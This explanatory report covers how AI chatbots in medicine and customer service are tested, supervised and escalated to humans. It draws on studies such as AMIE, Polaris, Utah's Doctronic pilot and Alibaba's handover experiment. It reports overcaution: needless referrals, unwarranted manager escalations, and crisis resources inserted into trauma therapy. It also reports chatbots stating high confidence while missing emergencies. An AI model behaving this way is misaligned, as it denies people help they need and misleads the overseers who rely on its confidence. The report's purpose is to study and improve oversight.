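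Simulated patients need testing too. The first version at Johns Hopkins invented and revised its medical history during the interview. The team then gave each patient about 200 fixed memories and had the software retrieve the five most relevant before every reply. After that, the patients' answers matched their case on 18 of 20 background facts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the patients consistent but doesn't show that real patients would disclose the same things.

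### When to trust a grader model

Nobody can read 12,000 conversations for every new version of a system, so testing at this scale depends on grader models. How well they agree with experts depends on what they are grading. In yes-or-no ratings at NatWest, GPT-4.1 agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on whether the system had followed the rules, got its facts right, kept to relevant details and summarised the case accurately. It agreed with them only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer was likely to be frustrated, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

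The grader may be only part of the problem, since people also disagree about empathy. NatWest does not report how often its experts agreed with each other, but Amazon does for its clinicians. In the area that covers empathy, health education and guidance, two clinicians came within one point of each other 63% of the time, while the grader models came within one point of the clinicians' average 80% of the time. So a deployer that wants to automate empathy grading first needs a definition that its own staff can apply consistently.

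Amazon's agreement figures, which run from 79% for clinical safety to 93% for conversational quality, are similar to NatWest's but use a looser standard, counting scores within one point of each other as agreement. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would meet that standard 52% of the time, and one point can be the difference between a pass and a fail. On clinical safety, the graders were stricter than the clinicians by almost a full point on average, which Amazon considers desirable. Being too strict is better than being too lenient, but a grader that is too strict on average can still miss particular errors that a clinician would catch.

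The two grader models were also among the ten models tested, and they came first and second overall. Amazon hid the models' names from the graders, but a model may still give higher scores to answers written in its own style. The top four scores ranged only from 4.16 to 4.25, so a small bias could change their order. A deployer can reduce this risk by choosing a grader from a different company than the one that built its system.

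Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a serious error, and that a grader judges 90% of the good conversations and 90% of the bad ones correctly. Out of 10,000 conversations, it will flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 990 of the 9,900 good ones. Only one in twelve flagged conversations contains a serious error, and the number of flags is about eleven times the number of bad conversations.

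Grader models are therefore most useful for comparing versions and for choosing which conversations people should read. They can check every transcript for wrong facts and broken rules. Staff should read the conversations with serious flags, some of the unflagged ones and, for now, most of those in which someone is distressed.

### Staff playing patients

Hippocratic AI tested its telephone system, Polaris, by having clinicians talk to it as patients would and flag anything that seemed unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues report 306,965 of these calls by 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses. The company's own nurses then checked the flags and graded each error as harmless or as carrying a risk of minor harm, severe harm or death. Physicians settled the complex cases.

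Over four versions of the system, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Errors that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% in an early version to 0.08%, and errors that could cause severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero. This is probably the best use of such calls, because the company could find and fix dangerous errors before any patient heard them.

The final percentages are less certain than they look, because an error counted only if the caller noticed it. A nurse will usually recognise a wrong dose, but may not notice that the system never mentioned a warning sign. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study, so the ones callers missed could be important. Nurses playing patients also know which symptoms are relevant. A real patient with heart failure might not mention his swollen ankles because he thinks his shoes caused the swelling.

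### Real patients under supervision

Brodeur and colleagues were cautious when they first tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with patients in Boston. They started with ten and then paused recruitment while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. The review gave no reason to change the procedure, so they went on to 100. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it on any of four safety grounds.

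No physician stopped a conversation, but three spoke up during or after one. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. None of these remarks met the criteria for a stop. Without supervision, however, nobody would have added the missing advice, so a deployer running a similar trial should count such remarks as well as stops.

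The patients were a relatively low-risk group. Clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint was about mental health, and people whose primary language wasn't English. Participants also needed a computer because the supervision software didn't work with phones. Even so, during the chat, two people turned out to have a pregnancy or mental health concern that didn't match the reason on their booking. Deployers that exclude such topics should expect some of them to come up anyway.

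No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send someone there. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

Brodeur and colleagues describe a cheaper form of supervision. A physician must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct most advice, but not advice that a patient acts on immediately.

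Google's later study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Participants used it on their own phones without a doctor on the call, and clinicians reviewed a sample of the conversations afterwards. The software randomly assigned people to a plain chatbot or to one of two versions given detailed instructions on visit preparation. All three ran on the same model, so any difference came from the instructions. AMIE's study could not have shown this because it had no comparison group.

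The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations. Among survey respondents, 73.8% of those who used the structured versions felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians also found the structured conversations more comprehensive.

Clinicians gave every step a good safety rating in 93.7% of the structured conversations and 96.4% of the plain ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe safety as similar. But with only 272 conversations reviewed, the data are compatible with the structured versions being anywhere from about 8 points worse to 3 points better. A middling rating doesn't mean that anyone was in danger.

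In the study, patients' ratings showed no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a satisfied patient may have had poor advice. Clinicians reviewed only completed conversations, and 42% ended before the preparation was complete. This would make the chatbots look better than they were if people tended to leave when the answers were bad. The study also excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy.

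### How many clean conversations are enough

A trial without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* conversations go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so the trial is evidence against a failure rate that high. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

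| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

AMIE's 100 conversations without a stop are therefore compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 3%. A clinic with 1,000 such conversations a month could have up to 30 that a doctor ought to interrupt. The 3% limit is slightly optimistic because the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients. Each model therefore has only about 50 conversations without a stop, which gives an upper limit of about 6%. If the three remarks by supervisors count as failures, the limit for all 100 conversations is just under 8%.

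Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If each lasts 20 minutes, a doctor would need 10,000 hours to watch them all, or more than five years of full-time work. If one conversation fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Deployers are unlikely to pay for this much supervision, so they usually have to reduce it before anyone can know how often the rarest failures happen.

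Test calls can provide a large sample at lower cost. The margins of error that Mukherjee and colleagues give suggest that they tested the final version on roughly 60,000 calls. None contained a severe error, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 1 in 20,000. That is impressively low, but Polaris has since handled more than ten million calls with patients. At the upper limit, about 500 of those would contain a severe error, though the true number could well be zero.

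The formula also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, the system stays the same, and someone would notice a failure. Running more conversations doesn't help if the trial excludes the people most at risk. For dangerous but uncommon situations, such as a patient with chest pain, a deployer learns more from several hundred varied simulations than from waiting for a few cases to turn up in a supervised trial.

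### Removing review step by step in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of human review. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The system may renew only medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it may not renew controlled substances or change a treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it covers 191 common drugs and excludes injectables.

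The plan has three phases. In the first, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy and can catch mistakes before they reach the patient. In the second, physicians review renewals afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the drug. In the third, they check a random sample.

Accounts differ on how much review the second phase involves. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes retrospective review for the next 1,000 patients, and Healthesystems says it covers every decision. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases. If reviewers find no dangerous renewals among 1,000 patients, the upper limit on their rate is 0.3%, but if they check only 100 of those patients and find none, it is 3%.

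Doctronic has published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal for about 72% of requests and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician thought the system had gathered enough information to renew.

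The 91% is the more informative figure because only the cases that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

The system erred more often on the side of caution. Physicians considered 31% of its referrals to them unnecessary, or about 9 of every 100 requests. This is a sensible balance for a new system, since an unnecessary referral mostly wastes time, although a delay can also harm a patient who is about to run out of tablets.

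About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit to the later phases.

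The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it will not apply in the second. News From The States reports that the state can change or cancel the programme if it misses its safety benchmarks. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

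Doctronic was still in the first phase in August, seven months after the start, so the agreement could expire before the company reaches the third phase. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

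Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals physicians found too cautious. This would help patients whose requests the system delays needlessly. But physicians have so far reviewed only the stricter version's decisions. Before a looser version renews prescriptions without prior review, physicians should check the kinds of requests it would newly approve.

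## Deciding when a human must step in

Any system that can call for a human has to balance missed problems against needless referrals, as Doctronic's prescription system does in Utah. The deployer has to list the events that call for escalation and decide how much evidence of each is enough to trigger it.

### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
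| A request for a human | "Can I talk to someone?" | A button, plus a model for indirect requests |
| An action beyond the system's authority | A refund after the deadline | A fixed rule |
| Repeated failure | The customer has rephrased one question three times | A counter, plus a model that judges whether each attempt failed |
| A danger sign | Crushing chest pain, or an overdose | A fixed rule for the plainest signs, a model for the rest |
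| Distress | A caller who is crying | A model |
| Low confidence | Two policies seem to apply and they conflict | A score that code compares with a threshold |

Fixed rules work best for events that are clear in the data, such as a button press, a date or an amount of money, and staff can test these rules thoroughly. Rules work badly when people can say the same thing in many different ways. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which catalogues failures of mental health chatbots, describes a chatbot that recognises "I want to kill myself" but misses a user who wonders whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. A keyword list also raises a false alarm when a customer complains that the queue is killing her.

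A system can combine the two by having a model answer narrow factual questions and code draw the conclusion. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a check of this kind for mental health chatbots' replies. A language model establishes fifteen facts about a conversation, and code adds one more by searching the reply for the American emergency numbers 911 and 988. Code then applies rules finalised by two trainee clinical psychologists to decide the outcome. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must contain a crisis resource.

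Staff can trace every verdict of this system to a rule and a fact, which is harder with a model that judges the whole reply at once. When the researchers gave the same model the written rules and asked for a verdict, it marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, although all 65 already had one. It found the resource in 54 of those 55 when asked only whether the reply contained one.

The direct judge did better on false crisis alarms, though, with a rate of 28.4% compared with 48.1% for the rule system. The rule system also treats any fact it can't establish as a sign of danger, which led it to block more replies. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, it blocked replies to 16% of borderline prompts, up from 6%, mostly because of the rewording. The psychologists saw this drawback and kept the cautious setting.

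Distress is a poor trigger to rely on alone because it often comes late. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an algorithm escalated chats when it detected frustration or scepticism. By then, human help was much less effective at restoring service quality. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own initiative could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. The chats the algorithm escalated may have been harder from the start, so timing may not explain the whole difference, but the finding is still a good reason to use triggers that fire before people become upset.

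### Counting across turns

Repeated failure is one such trigger, and detecting it requires a record of earlier turns. In the customer-service system that Wu and colleagues describe, the code that limits clarifying questions also counts requests for a human. It keeps both counts across turns and resets them when the customer changes the subject. The code also controls whether a human takes over, although the model can suggest a handover.

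Suppose a chatbot may ask two clarifying questions before it must transfer the customer to a human. A customer writes, "The card thing isn't working." The chatbot asks which card she means, and she answers, "The new one." It asks what happens when she uses it, and she answers, "It just doesn't." The chatbot has reached its limit, so the code transfers her. A keyword rule would have missed her because none of her messages contains an alarming word. A rule triggered by the word "human" would also transfer someone who only asks whether a human has checked their claim.

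Resetting the count means that a customer who gives up on one problem and tries another starts again from zero, so a deployer may want a second count for the whole conversation. There is little reason to make customers ask for a person more than once if the request is clear, and Spanish law will soon forbid large companies from doing so. Counting is more useful for ambiguous requests. Wu and colleagues do not report the limits they used or how often the handover decision was right.

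A chatbot also needs to remember danger signs from earlier in a conversation. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. The scripted user then declined, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five product lines with two versions in the study, the newer version stopped sooner.

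Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its recommendation to seek help, while the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety without referring them anywhere. Nobody has tested which approach gets more people to accept help. Across all the models, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. The models ran without a deployer's instructions, which might change their behavior. Still, a test of the first reply alone would have given all 17 almost the same score. A deployer shouldn't let the outcome depend on the model's default behavior. Code can flag the conversation as at risk after the first disclosure and keep the flag until a human has reviewed the conversation, even if the user changes the subject.

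A system can also make the right decision and fail to carry it out. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated customers with different habits. In 34 of the customer-service tasks, the policy required the agent to refuse a request, take a callback number and notify a manager. The models completed 71.6% of these conversations when the customer had no particular habits, but only 47.7% when the customer said "never mind" at the refusal, because the customer left before the agent had notified anyone. The simplest remedy is probably to notify the manager before announcing the refusal, and to take the number from the customer's record if it is listed there.

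The agents also made the opposite error, passing cases to a manager when the policy didn't call for it. Some simulated customers kept talking after the agent had approved and carried out their request, asking why the problem had happened. The agents passed 31.2% of these cases to a manager, compared with 3.8% for ordinary customers. Deng and colleagues found that the share of wrong decisions hardly changed with the customer's habits, so teaching the models the policy better would not have helped much.

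A deployer that measures escalation should assess separately whether the case warranted a human and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with one, as *SCOPE* (2026) does when scoring customer-service conversations. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts as a connection, but giving out a phone number or a general support address does not, because the customer still has to make the contact.

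### Weighing an error against a handover

For low confidence, the deployer has to choose a number. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *H* the cost of a handover and *E* the cost of an error. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If it hands over, the cost is *H*. Handing over is cheaper when

*H* < (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *H*/*E*.

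The system should escalate when its chance of being right, *p*, is below 1 minus the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold does as well if the system's estimate of *p* is accurate. They also prove that a consistent bias in the estimate raises the overall cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

Suppose each handover costs a shop $5 in staff time and a wrong answer costs it $50 on average. The chatbot should then answer when its confidence is above 1 − 5/50, or 90%, and hand over to a colleague when it is below that. This rule is workable because the shop can check a few hundred past answers to see how often the chatbot was right when its confidence was about 90%.

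Suppose a bank's fraud specialist costs $20 per case, and a customer is about to move $100,000 to an account that may belong to a thief. The confidence threshold for acting without the specialist is 1 − 20/100,000, or 99.98%. No confidence score can be trusted at that level. By the 3/*n* rule, the bank would need about 15,000 comparable cases without a single error to show that the system is right that often, and thieves would change their methods in the meantime. The bank therefore needs a fixed rule, such as sending every large payment to a new payee to a specialist, however confident the model is.

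The formula assumes that the human is always right. If shop staff are wrong 3% of the time, handing over removes less of the risk, and the shop's threshold falls from 90% to 87%. A bank specialist who is wrong once in a thousand cases would lower the bank's threshold only to 99.88%. The cost of a handover should also include the customer's wait, which may matter far more than the salary if the customer is ill.

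Triage needs a slightly different version, because sending someone to hospital counts as an error only if they didn't need to go. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the system should refer anyone whose chance of needing emergency care exceeds one in six. That ratio depends on local conditions. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, has one scoring scheme for places where hospitals have room and missing an emergency is by far the worst error, and another for places where hospitals are nearly full and needless referrals do more harm.

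Most deployers never tell the model how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission explains much of the earlier finding that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies. They gave the same cases to several models, including GPT-5-mini, on which the product reportedly ran. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. All the models were good at ranking the cases by urgency. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

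The size of that gain is uncertain because the emergencies came from only two illnesses. The team also could not access the version of ChatGPT Health used in the original study, and an unstated preference did not explain all of its shortfall. The broader finding, that models without instructions differed widely in how they weighed the two errors, is more secure. A deployer that states no ratio therefore accepts whatever ratio the model has. Stating one usually helps, although small models that answered without reasoning first barely responded, and the Claude models moved less than the instructions asked.

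### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

The cost rule needs an accurate *p*. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Language models are often not well calibrated, and the level of confidence at which they act also varies between models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both in eight models. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model received a case and a hint with a known accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

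The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would be expected to escalate most cases even with a perfect hint. A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A deployer that swaps one model for another could therefore multiply its handovers, or nearly eliminate them, without changing its instructions.

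To measure calibration, the researchers removed the hint and compared the accuracy implied by each model's behaviour with its true accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide miscalibration. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

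The next experiment set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

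Further training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. It then made almost every choice correctly, including on a set of film preferences not seen in training. But when they removed the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the 4-to-1 ratio. The model had learned the calculation but still couldn't estimate its own accuracy, so a deployer has to supply that figure from its own records, preferably for each type of question.

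These are small or older models making yes-or-no predictions, so newer ones may do better. Stated confidence was just as unhelpful in a test of larger models on psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency, each in one long message with all the facts needed for the decision. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately.

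The chatbots stated high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, including all 23 of these errors. A rule that escalated answers below high confidence would therefore have caught none of the errors. Asking again would probably not have exposed many of them either, because the chatbots gave nearly the same ratings when the researchers repeated a message.

The chatbots' explanations were more useful than their confidence ratings. The chatbots often detected that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but assigned a lower urgency because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. A fixed rule that treats the inability to stay safe as an emergency in itself could correct some of these ratings.

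Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most in other cases. Some of these errors reflect real ambiguity, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed on its urgency level only 63% of the time. The cases were synthetic, and no chatbot had to ask for a missing fact. Chatbots could miss a larger share of emergencies in live conversations, where patients leave things out.

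### How a crisis detector works

Because a model's confidence is a weak signal, developers often build a separate detector for suicide and violence. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe a three-part detector from Sword Health, an American company that employs most of them.

A small classifier reads each new message together with the whole conversation so far and labels it as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms. A larger model then checks each alarm and dismisses figures of speech, academic questions, and accounts of past events with no sign of current risk. If it confirms an alarm, the system adds instructions for the main model to acknowledge what the person said, ask for clarification if the risk is ambiguous, and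 offer suitable crisis resources. The main model still writes the reply, so the conversation doesn't suddenly switch to a script.

The researchers tested the design on simulated conversations based on real accounts of mental health problems. Five licensed psychologists labelled the risk, and a conversation counted as risky if any one of them thought so. The detector had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 over whole conversations, but its sensitivity for individual messages was only 0.57.

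The lower figure partly reflects timing. In 264 risky conversations, the detector first raised the alarm at the same message as the psychologists 55% of the time, one turn late 14% of the time, and two or more turns late 21% of the time. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, they picked the same message only 61% of the time. Still, a two-turn delay matters if the person has already taken the tablets.

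To test the protocol, the researchers continued each risky conversation twice, once with it and once without. The psychologists rated the replies without knowing which version used the protocol. The estimated rate of proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat as the main model, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, which had much weaker safeguards of its own. The psychologists agreed only moderately on this rating, but their disagreement alone is unlikely to explain gains this large.

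"Proper escalation" here means a proportionate reply with suitable questions and crisis resources, whether or not a human joins the conversation. Under the *SCOPE* standard, a reply that only gives a crisis line's number would not count as an escalation. A hospital or bank that adopts this design must also connect the confirmed alarm to its own staff.

### Why most crisis alarms are false

About two-thirds of the test conversations contained a risk, and 92% of the detector's alarms were correct. In real services, a much smaller share of conversations involve someone in crisis. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, 500 of which involve someone at risk. The first column of figures uses the detector's results for whole conversations. The second uses its results for single written prompts from a public dataset, where its sensitivity was 0.88 and its specificity 0.98.

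| | Sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.88, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations caught | 460 | 440 |
| At-risk conversations missed | 40 | 60 |
| False alarms | 14,925 | 1,990 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3% | 18% |
| Staff time at five minutes per alarm | about 1,280 hours | about 200 hours |

At a specificity of 0.85, 15% of the 99,500 safe conversations trigger false alarms. These 14,925 false alarms far outnumber the 460 true ones. Raising the specificity to 0.98 removes most of the false alarms but causes the system to miss 20 more people.

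If these were two settings of one detector, the deployer could calculate the cost of choosing the more sensitive one. It would find 20 more people and add 12,935 false alarms, which is about 54 hours of staff time for each extra person found. At $40 an hour, that is roughly $2,200 per person. Many deployers would consider this well worth paying if they had enough staff and the staff kept reading the alarms carefully after the first thousand.

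Specificity could be higher in live use than in the test, because the test's safe conversations came from accounts of mental health problems, which are easier to mistake for a crisis than a question about a parcel. But it could also be lower, because real people are more ambiguous and inconsistent than simulated ones.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any software's ratings and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A grader model that Slingshot used to audit past conversations had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its alarms were correct and its specificity was 99.2%. With only six true cases, its real sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The users had agreed to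 share their data and may differ from those who hadn't.

Ash shows why it helps to have two independent safeguards. Its live detector reads only what the user writes, while the main model has its own training in handling risk. The audit of 20,000 conversations found 80 in which the live detector had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the main model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. When one user referred to self-harm in an invented code of shapes and colours, the detector missed it, but the main model recognised it and offered help.

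### The harm of escalating too often

When 3% of alarms are true, a reviewer reads about 32 false ones for each person at risk. People who see that many false alarms start to skim, and they may dismiss the true one as quickly as the rest. This alarm fatigue can cancel much of the benefit of a sensitive detector.

Within months, Slingshot's clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms from its grader model, which read each conversation four times. In September 2025, they reviewed every conversation that the grader had flagged at least once and the live detector had missed, and they confirmed a risk in only 45 of 276, or 16%. So in December the company began requiring three flags out of four, and clinicians then confirmed a risk in 35 of 68, or 51%. The company had some evidence that the change was safe, because in September none of the 318 conversations with one or two flags involved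 someone at risk who got no crisis resources. A deployer that tightens its threshold to save time should first check for such cases among the conversations it would stop reviewing.

Unneeded escalation can also damage trust. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt and immediately gets a hotline number may decide not to mention such things again. In therapy, the interruption can spoil the treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately relive a painful memory and distress is part of the method. The models tended to calm the patient or insert crisis resources into the exercise, and for three of the four, scores for therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 at the highest severity. Other language models did the scoring,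 so the exact numbers call for some caution. A detector for such a service still needs to take these exercises into account without ignoring real danger during them.

The most intrusive mistake is an unnecessary emergency call. A man who tells his bank's chatbot that he "can't go on like this" may be complaining about its fees. If the system sends the police to his home, he may be frightened or humiliated, and he is unlikely to confide in the bank again.

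Much of this harm comes from giving every alarm the same response. When a sign is doubtful, the chatbot can ask a question, as in Sword Health's protocol, and the man with the fees can then explain what he meant. When a user is describing the past, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and lets the main model continue the conversation. Alerting staff costs more, and calling an ambulance costs more still, so each should require stronger evidence than the step before. The cost rule applies at every step, with a different *H* each time. A plain statement of immediate danger should go straight to a person.

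## Making the handover to a human work

A human who takes over a failing conversation does not automatically rescue it. The best evidence comes from the Alibaba field experiment mentioned earlier, which ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats.

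### The Alibaba experiment

For the first two weeks of the month, people handled every chat. Alibaba then gave 302 randomly assigned workers an AI agent that could deal with standard problems, more than half of them about payments. These workers supervised the agent's chats and handled their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers continued without the agent.

Two monitoring programs checked each of the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration or doubt and the other for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either program could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted. In all, a person took over in 65% of the agent's chats.

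Customers rated the service from 1 to 5. Introducing the agent lowered ratings by 0.41 points in the kinds of chat that suited it. It also shortened these chats by about 15%, with no clear change in how many customers made contact again about the same problem within a week. The researchers then matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one handled by a person alone, and compared them by how the agent's part had ended.

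| Who triggered the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, because the request was beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker, unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (borderline) | Down 0.524 |
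| Nobody, so the agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

(The paper itself gives the lengths as 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5% longer and 64.6% shorter. Those are differences in logarithms, which the table converts into ordinary percentages.)

People who took over chats made up for the agent's technical limits, though the chats took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. But roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over, because these were so common. Customers in those chats came back no more often than others, so the agent had apparently solved their problems. The researchers suspect that customers disliked the way it communicated, which better handovers would not have changed.

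The researchers think the result in the second row arose because workers saw little chance of saving a chat with a frustrated customer and so tried less hard. After taking over such a chat, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover. According to a language model's scores of the transcripts, they also asked for less information and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

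That is plausible, but the difference is only about one message, and a worker who arrives late may have less left to do. Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but, as the paper describes it, earned pay based only on volume for chats that suited the agent. If so, they had no financial reason to spend extra time on an angry customer.

The other likely cause is late intervention. Workers who stepped in unprompted, and so earlier, had far fewer repeat contacts, a difference too large to be due to chance. Their ratings also fell less, but this result is less certain because few customers left a rating and the margins of error overlap. The matching accounted for how upset a customer sounded in the first message, but some people would have become angry with anyone, so the 0.928 probably overstates the damage the agent did.

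The agent also improved the chats that workers handled alone. Workers who had it switched away from these chats less often, and their ratings on them rose by 0.09 points. The gain is small, but these chats made up 94% of the total. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly. A deployer that puts its supervisors in a separate team would probably lose this benefit. Specialists might spot trouble sooner, but the researchers expect that dealing mostly with angry customers would exhaust them and erode their other skills.

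The agent dates from 2024, and a current one should need help with far fewer than 65% of its chats. It may also write in a way customers prefer. The finding about late handovers is likely to hold for longer, because it depends on how people deal with customers who are already angry. Better models could make the problem worse for staff, since the cases that still reach them will be harder on average.

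### Four ways to supervise

Alibaba's workers took over when an alarm sounded or when they noticed trouble. A deployer can also have staff watch conversations live, approve advice before the system releases it, or review conversations afterwards.

| Method | Staff time needed | How attention fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | The full length of every conversation | Nothing goes wrong for hours, so people stop looking closely |
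| Taking over on an alarm | Only the flagged conversations, but someone must be free at all times | The worker arrives without knowing the case, and false alarms encourage skimming |
| Approving advice before release | About 60% of a full consultation, in one comparison | A fluent draft is easy to approve, and long notes are tiring to check |
| Reviewing afterwards | As much as the deployer chooses, at any hour | Reviews slip because nobody is waiting, and the person may already have acted |

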